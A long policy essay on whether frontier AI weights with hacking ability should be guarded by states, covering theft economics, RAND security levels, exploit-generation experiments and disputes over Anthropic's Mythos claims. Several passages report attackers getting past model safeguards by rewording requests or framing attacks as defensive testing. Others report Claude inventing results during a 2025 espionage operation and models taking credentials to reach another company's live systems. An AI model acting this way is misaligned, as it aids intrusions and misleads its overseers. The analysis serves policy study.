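# Offensive Cyber Capability as a Reason to Treat Frontier AI Model Weights as Strategic Assets

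## Model weights, zero-days and what makes an asset strategic

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into other people's computer systems, and the most advanced AI models now have a good deal of it. They find unknown flaws in software, write the code that exploits them and carry out much of a break-in with little human help. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files, and anyone with a copy of those files and enough computing power can run the model. Some officials and researchers conclude that states should protect the files as they protect weapons or secrets. Others answer that the capability spreads too fast for protection to achieve much, that it matters mainly to criminals, or that it helps defenders as much as attackers. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what a thief would gain from the weights, how an attack on a network proceeds,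 and what "strategic asset" means.

### What possession adds to access

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs become useful. The finished weights hold the results of that training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, would take chips, data and know-how as well as money.

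Someone who steals the weights needs only two more things to run the model: its architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers have to know it and any of them could memorize it, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Newer models cost more to run. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the running costs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at roughly five times those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Running Mythos Preview still costs little compared with training it.

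A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Their size helps defenders somewhat, since a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than a few pages of design notes. Otherwise, weights can be copied like any file. The owner keeps the original, the copy works just as well, and nobody can recall it once it has spread. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A leak does not necessarily involve a break-in, however, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the International AI Safety Report with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

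Paying customers use a model through the developer's servers, without access to its weights, so the developer keeps control at several points. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and screens inputs and outputs for signs of misuse, such as requests for malicious code. It can also monitor accounts and close them. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, and note that the provider can easily disrupt it by suspending the attacker's accounts.

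The trained refusals are the only one of these controls that is part of the stolen files, and a thief can remove them with a little further training on harmful examples. The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses the model or cut off access. An intelligence service would value that privacy, because it would rather not show a foreign company its list of targets. The thief can also go on training the model for attack work. Experts cited by IAPS have warned that China's cyber ranges, simulated networks on which operators practise attacks on critical infrastructure, could supply the training data.

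How much a thief gains from stealing weights depends on how well the developer's controls restrain customers, and those controls are imperfect. According to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 to automate between 80 and 90 percent of an operation without stealing any weights. A customer can also copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs, which engineers call distillation. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and use it as freely as a thief could use a stolen one, though Bengio and colleagues found such models less capable on average than closed ones. The gain from a theft is therefore the difference between the stolen model with its controls off and the best model the thief could have got by paying or downloading.

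### How an attack proceeds

An intrusion campaign is a whole operation against one or more networks, from choosing targets to taking data. Many campaigns start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. A known vulnerability is one that somebody has publicly disclosed, often with a patch that many users have not installed. Some vulnerabilities fall between these categories because the maker knows about them but has not yet fully fixed them.

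Known vulnerabilities are plentiful. RAND counted almost 30,000 reports over a decade in the most severe category alone. Zero-days in use are much scarcer. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. This count includes only detected zero-days, and the attackers most skilled at using them are the hardest to detect.

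To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access or control. A sophisticated exploit has traditionally taken days or weeks of expert labour, according to IAPS. For old flaws, other people have already done that work, and ready-made toolkits let someone with very little expertise try many exploits against a target. Old flaws stay useful to attackers for years. RAND describes a ransomware operation that ran from 2015 to 2018, used vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2012 and reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million. The breach of the password company LastPass began on an employee's home computer, with a flaw that the software's maker had patched more than two years earlier.

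Attackers can get in without exploiting a software flaw. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that 32% of the intrusions investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, began with exploits. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks an employee into granting access by phone, accounted for 11%, and email phishing for 6%. Another 10% began with an earlier compromise, often one that a different group had made and handed over. For attacks on cloud services, SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's figures as 23% for voice phishing, 16% for stolen credentials and only 6% for exploits.

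Verizon, the telecoms company, draws on a wider pool of incidents and found nearly the same share for exploits. Exploited vulnerabilities were the starting point for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, while abuse of stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) adds that exploits ranked first for the first time in the survey's 19 years. The data are from 2025, so they predate the latest frontier models. Neither firm's headline share separates zero-days from known flaws, so both figures are upper limits on the share of breaches that began with a zero-day.

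Once inside, attackers move from the first machine towards the ones that hold what they want. They can use further exploits to do this, but passwords and badly configured systems are often enough. Citing Verizon's data, Passwork reports that credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share that begin with it. Passwork sells password-management software, so it has an interest in this finding. Attackers take the data last, and by then one who holds a legitimate user's permissions can simply copy files. In Mandiant's cases, the median time before detection was 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage.

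An attacker comes close to needing a zero-day only when breaking into or through a system whose owner has installed the patches, secured the accounts and trained the staff. Few owners have done all of that, but those who have include many of the organisations that foreign governments most want to enter, and IAPS notes that states have long spent money on zero-days for such targets. Kutscher describes espionage groups attacking routers and similar devices, which ordinary security software cannot monitor, and estimates that in 2025 exploitation came on average seven days before the patch. A model could therefore be a formidable tool for crime without finding a zero-day, but skill at finding them matters much more if the worry is about rival states.

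### Three claims behind the word "strategic"

Model weights are a strategic asset if losing them to a rival would shift power between states enough to justify state protection in addition to the owner's own. People who call AI models strategic often conflate three claims, none of which implies the next: that a stolen model would be dangerous, that it would give its holder an edge over rivals, and that the state should therefore guard it.

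Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, supply a way to pull them apart. They express an asset's strategic level as a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party making the decision, so a firm or a single branch of the armed forces will give it too little attention if left to itself. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. Because the three terms are multiplied, an asset that scores near zero on any one of them is not strategic, however high it scores on the other two. Ding and Dafoe's example is the machine gun, which infantry cannot do without but which most nations can easily build or buy. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization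 instead, because its benefits spread to everybody, including rivals. Even nuclear weapons may score low on externality, because the states that have them already bear the full costs and benefits.

Tests and real incidents can show whether a stolen model would be dangerous enough to be important, and one that let criminals shut down hospitals clearly would be. But the same model might give no government an edge if rival governments could already do as much with their own hackers or models. Whether a government has an edge depends on how its capabilities compare with its rivals' and how long it stays ahead. IAPS points out that each zero-day loses some of its strategic value if many actors come to find the same flaws independently, but that a state with enough computing power might stop stockpiling and instead find flaws on demand in whatever software its target runs.

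Even if the weights confer an edge, that alone does not justify state protection, because the developer already has strong commercial reasons to protect its most expensive product from theft. The case for state involvement depends on whether the firm is unwilling or unable to protect the weights as well as the country needs. It may be unwilling because a theft would lose it sales and its lead, while much of the damage from attacks with the stolen model would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. They also note that private companies may be unable to protect themselves adequately, since they lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold.

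Ding and Dafoe were thinking mainly about investment and supply, not theft, and they thought AI's benefit to the whole economy was the most strategic thing about it. Their framework therefore has to be extended a little to cover weights, but one of their examples shows why this is worth doing. They report that rivals have struggled to copy American stealth fighters because the necessary knowledge is held in organisations, and stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers would not transfer it. Someone who stole a model's weights, however, would have most of what was hard to produce, because it is in the file.

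Calling an asset strategic brings it money and high-level attention, and the United States has misapplied the label before. In the 1980s American officials treated all "high-tech" industries as strategic and worried about a trade deficit in them, using figures that included scales and cash registers. Counting by product instead of by industry turned a $17 billion deficit into a $3.5 billion surplus. Washington also persuaded Japan and other countries to limit exports of machine tools in general, although the United States depended on imports of only a few specialised types. The limits held back new European suppliers who were beginning to reduce that dependence. Ding and Dafoe add that an asset's strategic level changes with circumstances, including how quickly a technology spreads between countries. A particular model's weights might therefore be strategic for only a few months.

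### RAND's five security levels

How much protection weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND consulted about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting known software flaws to bribery and armed break-in. It also defined five security levels, each based on the type of attacker it should stop.

| Level | The attacker it is meant to stop |
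|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more skilled ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts, including capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist organisations and the developer's own disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
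| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND says a system at any of its first four security levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but that an SL5 system could only "plausibly be claimed" to. At SL3 the defender has to assume that an attacker may have some zero-days, and at SL4 that the attacker has many, so RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The theft of a model that is good at finding zero-days poses an additional risk, because the thief can use the model to help steal the next one.

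In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved with the means then available, and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some believed that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

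## The case for state protection of cyber-capable weights

RAND's judgement that SL5 would probably require government help is part of a longer argument that began before models were much use for hacking. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency and that agencies would do whatever it took to get into the companies building it. He made the prediction in *lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) wanted Washington to treat those companies as "strategic national assets". Both were thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, which they expected but which did not yet exist.

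Offensive cyber capability lets people make the same case from what models already do. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, described the change to a US congressional commission in April 2026. China had until recently had only limited reasons to steal American AI, according to Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, but the leading models were starting to give their users a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

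1. A frontier model produces something scarce that armed forces and intelligence services want, namely working exploits for well-defended targets.
2. Someone who copies the weights gets the whole capability.
3. The thief can run many copies at once.
4. Nobody can undo the theft.
5. A private company cannot hold off a leading intelligence service alone.
6. The state should therefore help to guard the weights.

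Few people make this whole argument. IAPS comes closest to the full cyber version. Others argue for one or two of its premises, and some accept the early premises but reject the conclusion.

### Exploits made to order

Only highly specialised experts and hackers used to be able to find zero-days, as Goldstein points out in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments that wanted zero-days for their own operations hired such people or bought from them, and built up stockpiles of undisclosed exploits for later use. A stockpile often fits its owner's needs badly. Each exploit works only against particular software, sometimes only certain versions, and stops working on any machine whose owner patches the flaw, so an agency with a large stockpile may still have nothing for the system it most wants to enter.

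IAPS describes an alternative, finding flaws on demand, that would reverse the order of work. A state's operators would first choose the target, find out what software it runs and get a copy. They would then have the model search the copy for flaws and write an exploit. If a patch later closed the hole, they could run the model again. A stolen model can therefore keep replacing patched exploits for as long as the software has flaws it can find, while a stolen stockpile shrinks with every patch.

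Lohn notes that AI companies now have a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities, which makes them more enticing to spies. The backlog will lose its value as software makers patch the vulnerabilities, but the companies also hold the weights of the models that found those flaws, and the weights will stay valuable for longer.

If models can write exploits on demand, a state's computing power matters more and the number of skilled hackers it employs matters less. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan tested part of this claim on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Heelan gave them a zero-day in a small JavaScript interpreter and asked for exploits in six scenarios, each with its own defences and goal. They wrote more than 40 distinct working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in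 all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

Most of the tasks took less than an hour, and a full run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost $50, or about $150 including the other attempts Heelan ran in parallel. Harder tasks needed more tokens, but using more kept producing solutions, and Heelan ran out of budget before finding the models' limit. Heelan concludes that people should start planning for a world in which a state's ability to write exploits and break into networks depends on how many tokens it can process.

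The experiment is better evidence about writing exploits than about breaking into networks. An agent writing an exploit can work on its own copy of the software, fail any number of times and check automatically whether an attempt has worked. Inside a live network, one wrong move can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan acknowledges this difference, and also that the test program was at least ten times smaller and simpler than its counterparts in Chrome and Firefox.

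For whole attacks, IAPS cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models on simulated networks. Giving models 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59%. Because performance rose much less than computing power, an attacker would probably gain more by spreading extra computing power over many targets than by using it all on one. IAPS expects that, if trends hold, agents able to run entire operations with little or no human help could appear by the end of the decade. States could then launch operations on demand that now take months to prepare.

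### Copying, running and recalling a model

RAND is the main source for the claim that the weights contain most of what a thief would want. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a developer. But a model's skill at attacking also depends on the software around it, which gives it tools and keeps it on task through a long operation. IAPS cites an experiment in which Anthropic's smallest model of 2024, equipped with such software, completed simulated attacks and outperformed larger models that lacked it. A thief would have to build or steal that software too, and a rival who was already good at building it would have less need to steal the weights.

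Running many copies of a model takes many chips, so American limits on chip exports to China also limit what China could do with a stolen model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion essay, describes how Chinese developers could get around the limits by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that need less computing power, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done with a model of its own. However, distillation loses some of the original model's capability, and attacking the hardest targets might require the capability that is lost.

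The claim that nobody can undo a theft is the least disputed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the same point about weights that developers publish on purpose, which they can no longer control after release. If an exploit is stolen, a government that discovers the loss can warn the software's maker, and the resulting patch makes the exploit useless wherever people install it. No patch can disable a stolen model. The closest equivalent would be for its owner to run the original against all the software that matters and get the flaws fixed before the thief can use them. The harm from a theft may still be temporary if the model's advantage lasts only months.

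### Why a company might need the state

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. According to the paper, AI developers face threats from states that no company can address alone. The proposal the experts ranked most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. RAND, which employs several of the others, had independent reviewers check for bias.

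Lohn explains that many AI developers are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and that their business depends on giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology. An Institute for Progress essay by members of the RAND team adds two economic reasons why developers would underinvest in security. One is an externality in Ding and Dafoe's sense: a foreign power could hide a backdoor in an AI system for wartime use without hurting the developer's profits in peacetime. The other is competition, since a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind rivals that did not. The essay also argues that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations.

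The measures needed at that level already resemble those that governments use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites the rules that American agencies follow for rooms where they keep classified information and for shielding equipment that leaks radio signals. Companies could copy some of these measures without help, but they cannot threaten a foreign state with retaliation.

None of this proves that a company could protect its weights with the state's help. The most pessimistic of RAND's experts think nothing can seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. If they are right, companies cannot protect their weights alone, but it does not follow that the state should protect them, since its help would not prevent the theft either. Help might still be worthwhile if it delayed the thief by several months, because by then the stolen model might no longer be among the best.

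### Guarding weights and restricting access

Only some of the people who describe these models as weapons want the state to guard the weights. IAPS, for example, calls models like Mythos Preview strategic assets and asks Congress to work with industry to protect AI developers and the data centres that host their models from theft, disloyal employees and supply-chain tampering. The Cipher Brief's essay recommends that the government share intelligence about attackers, publish voluntary security guidelines and designate AI as critical infrastructure, with one agency responsible for supporting it.

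Lohn would go further and require specific security measures of developers large enough to afford them. Lohn suggests the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might issue directives if Congress will not pass a law, as another agency has done for pipelines and railways. Lohn also thinks Congress should demand proof that developers can protect their technology before giving them public support. In the same testimony, Lohn describes the danger that AI will greatly boost China's intrusions as "more hypothetical than realized" at that date, so the case for standards does not depend on the damage having started.

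IFP's essay proposes a two-to-three-year national programme to develop the tools for SL5, whether or not anyone is required to use them immediately. It would end with data centres that the government owns and runs with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Arnold's plan is the most demanding. For the riskiest models, it would classify the weights and training methods as state secrets, require security clearances for staff and have the government audit the data centres. It would identify those models partly by their capacity to plan and act on their own, so a model could be very good at hacking and still fall outside the strictest tier. More recently, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argued that Washington must treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a business decision left to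 them.

A second group wants to control who can use the models, or who can build rival ones. In the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, a former official of the US National Security Council called the new American models "the most capable cyberweapons ever built". The former official proposes to stop selling AI chips to China, restrict chipmaking equipment and block Chinese access to American models, and thinks this could extend the American lead from seven months to 18 or more, but does not ask the state to protect the weights from theft. According to the online journal Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, wanted developers to prove that models are safe before release, as drug makers must. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was itself choosing which companies could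 use new models.

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues for managed access, binding rules and diplomacy because restricting a model's release "only buys time". Goldstein, who is more pessimistic, describes Mythos Preview's abilities as potentially the most destructive cyberweapon in history, but expects efforts to contain them to fail, because code leaks and leading companies usually match each other within months. Goldstein mostly agrees with the case for state protection about the danger, but believes that only the AI industry, not the government, can contain the risks at present.

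Neither guarding the weights nor licensing access to the model is enough alone, because the first addresses only spies who copy the files and the second only customers who misuse or distil the model. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, a failure of access control that required no theft of weights. Restricting access also gives rivals a stronger motive to steal the weights. Lohn observes that because Mythos Preview was not available to try, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

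### What could break the argument

Few people dispute that weights can be copied or that a stolen copy cannot be recovered. The argument's more disputable claims are that a model's exploits are scarce, that states are the ones who gain from them, and that government help would make a difference.

| Evidence | Claim at stake | Finding that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that AI systems have found | Models produce exploits for well-defended targets | The exploits work only on small or neglected software |
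| AI agents' record inside networks | Computing power turns into attacks | Agents fail, or defenders catch them, in networks that people actively protect |
| Zero-day prices and government stockpiles | The exploits are scarce | Leading states already have, or can cheaply buy, all they need |
| Gains to criminals and to states | The exploits are a military and intelligence good | Nearly all the gain goes to criminals using known vulnerabilities |
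| The lag between leading models and their rivals | The exploits stay scarce after a theft | Rivals build or download an equal model before a thief can make much use of the stolen one |
| Defenders' use of the same models | A stolen model keeps finding usable flaws | Defenders find and patch those flaws first |
| Security at AI companies | Companies need the state's help, and it would work | Companies can cope alone, or nobody can stop a leading state |

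Some of these findings would weaken the case for state protection more than others. If rivals needed only a few months to catch up, protection would still have some value during that time, though perhaps not tens of billions of dollars' worth. If criminals benefited most, governments would still have good reason to require strong security, much as they do for explosives, but for public safety rather than the balance of power between states.

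## The case against calling the weights strategic assets

Sceptics doubt that stealing a model's weights would give one state much advantage over another. Some think a rival can get the same capability without stealing anything. Others think spies need other things more than exploits, and still others think AI companies have exaggerated how dangerous their models are.

### Getting the capability without stealing it

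A rival could wait for an open-weight model that does the same job. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the effort to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe a precedent in *Sovereign by necessity*. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but academic publications and open-source software spread the knowledge, and by 2000 Washington had dropped most of the restrictions.

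The reply is that a temporary lead can still be worth having. In April 2026 the AI policy writer Dean Ball expected capabilities like those of Mythos Preview to be generally available within one to two years, but he also called Mythos Preview the first model whose theft by an adversary felt like "a major deal". The blogger thezvi quotes both judgements in *Claude Mythos #2* and adds that the leading American companies will have something better by then. If so, older weights would lose their value while the newest kept theirs, and the state would be guarding a succession of models.

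A rival could also rent the model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the state-sponsored group that automated most of an espionage operation with Claude in 2025 did it by presenting the work to the model as defensive security testing. Uren describes a much less skilled attacker, a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and carried on. Uren attributes this to providers being unable to tell legitimate security work from criminal hacking without knowing what the user intends.

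Both attackers used models that anyone could pay to use. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in May 2026, and that OpenAI gave models with looser controls only to vetted defenders. Renting also leaves a record with the provider. Anthropic detected the 2025 operation and could say that it had targeted roughly thirty organisations. A criminal can accept that risk and open another account, but an intelligence service has more to lose if detected. Distillation avoids some of that exposure but yields a weaker model.

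### What an intelligence service needs besides exploits

An intelligence service that stole the weights and could make as many exploits as it liked would still have to know which machines held the information it wanted, get in without alerting anyone, keep its access for as long as the information was useful, and employ analysts to make sense of what it collected. Mandiant found that espionage intrusions went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, which suggests that much of the work comes after entry. Stolen weights would not supply the organisation needed for this work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on the costs of creating and managing organisational capability.

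The models' record so far gives this argument some support. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In the 2025 operation, Claude overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work, and only a small number of the roughly thirty targets were compromised. The hacker in Addis Ababa edited a CV on the same server used to launch the attacks, which gave investigators a full name and location. Security companies told Axios that even the newest models produced the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026).

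One answer is that a stolen model would supply some of the missing labour as well as the exploits. In 2025 Claude also scouted the targets, collected passwords, moved through the networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote up its work. Woodward and Rogoyski believe that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing that limit. But they are referring to attacks of all kinds, including ransomware, and a criminal who wants more victims needs less secrecy than a spy.

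The better answer, I think most defenders of the strategic label would agree, concerns who the thief is likely to be.

The leading services already have target lists, analysts and long practice at staying hidden, so exploits may be what they lack, but outsiders cannot tell. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi also quotes, thought that competent attackers with access to Mythos Preview would mostly not cause huge economic damage but might seriously undermine American national security. Greenblatt added that this depended on what holds back state cyber programmes, and was very uncertain about that. Public evidence does less to settle this sceptical argument than any of the others.

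### Known flaws and weak passwords

Less than a third of the break-ins that Verizon and Mandiant studied began with an exploit, old or new. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run campaigns seen so far also relied on familiar weaknesses: unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They write that AI makes such gaps easier to exploit but does not yet get attackers into organisations whose basic security is sound. On this view, a government would protect itself better by getting its hospitals and ministries to install patches than by guarding a model.

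The 2025 operation is good evidence for the sceptics because a state was behind it, yet the attackers used mostly open-source tools against targets that included government bodies, technology companies and banks. If state hackers can break into such organisations with ordinary methods, they have less reason to steal a model that can produce zero-day exploits.

But most of the attempts failed, and the attackers might have succeeded more often with better exploits. Counting break-ins also gives the same weight to a dental practice and a defence ministry, while the strategic case rests on the few targets that ordinary methods cannot reach. The claim about sound security is also becoming dated, since it draws on an analysis from November 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards found a previously unknown vulnerability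 and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models also obtained credentials, so the incident does not show what a zero-day alone could have done.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic explained that it gave access to a limited group first so that they could secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Outsiders could check only a few examples, because more than 99% of the flaws were still undisclosed.

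Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI companies carry more debt relative to income than most other industries would tolerate, and must keep investors confident. They suggest that some announcements about dangerous models might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old term for frightening customers into buying. The security researcher Dawid Moczadło called the Mythos announcement a great hype machine for a company planning to go public, and said that GPT-5.4 and Opus had already found zero-days in the Linux kernel without human help.

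A motive to exaggerate does not prove exaggeration, but several researchers tested the claim. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, gave eight small or cheap models the faulty code from two of Anthropic's examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security gave five examples to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each made eight attempts per flaw.

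| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function, with hints | All eight models found it | One model explained it fully, another in part |
| Vidoc Security | The faulty file, which the model first divided into chunks | Both models found it in 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep | The faulty file, undivided | No model gave a fully correct answer | No model gave a fully correct answer |
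| Semgrep | The faulty function alone | The three leading closed models identified the problem | Mostly partial answers |

The last two companies both tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which did much better when Vidoc had them divide the file first. This supports Fort's main claim that the system around a model matters as much as the model. But all three testers knew where the flaw was and started the models at the right file or function. Mythos Preview, by contrast, found the FreeBSD flaw after scanning hundreds of files for several hours.

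Fort answered this objection in *System Over Model* by having cheap models scan the entire FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, the core code of each system. They found the FreeBSD flaw, and *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, puts the cost at under $100. Clearbluejar then tried two open-weight models on about 50 files. One found the flaw on a second run, but reported it among many false alarms. Fort had run into the same problem. Most of the small models still reported a flaw when shown the repaired FreeBSD code, and only one called the code safe every time. Neither a defender nor an attacker gains much from a scan if they have to check thousands of false alarms.

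None of these testers built a working exploit, and Fort concedes that this step may depend more on frontier models. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, tests this step on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview reached the most severe outcome on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the ExploitBench team verified the results. In July, British and American government testers found that the most capable closed models averaged 20, while the open-weight Kimi K3 managed none.

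The best-known sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but Stenberg's team accepted only one, which was of low severity. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he also found that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws.

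SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many people in the industry attribute the result to curl's unusually strong security. The essay on whether the capabilities are overstated makes the same point and contrasts curl with Firefox, where Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 security fixes in April. But curl still had many flaws to find. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a batch for October that included one of high severity, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021. By November the year's total had reached 81. Some of those flaws may be in newer code, and many people searching for months will find more than a single scan does. Even so, curl's strong security cannot be the only reason Mythos Preview found so little.

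Anthropic's tools did not do much better on curl later. In November the company's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Most of the others were real bugs with no bearing on security. But every one of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in recent months involved AI in some way, and they were accurate and numerous enough to exhaust the people handling them.

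Results from later models mostly support the sceptics' view on finding flaws. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) notes that by May the UK's AI Security Institute had judged GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, comparable to Mythos Preview. For one class of access-control flaw, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* reports detection rates of 13.9% for Mythos, 38.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 34.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $3.35 a run.

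The sceptics have commercial interests too. AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep all sell security tools that compete with or build on such models, and Schneier, who cited AISLE's work, advises the company. Still, their published results show fairly clearly that Anthropic's model was much less exceptional at finding flaws than the announcement suggested, but that it did lead in writing exploits. If cheap models can find serious flaws, as the replications suggest, there is less reason to guard one company's weights, but attacks are also more likely.

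### What the label costs

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and the French president said European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight.

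The controls also cut defenders off from the models. Officials imposed them after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but CEPA, a think tank, argues that the researchers had only got the model to identify and repair faulty code, which defenders do every day. Anthropic showed the research to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". Anthropic's choice of reviewer is a reason for caution, but attackers and defenders do start from the same list of flaws.

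Controls like these can also shorten the lead they are meant to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski compare them with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Because the United States could deny the signal in a crisis, Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

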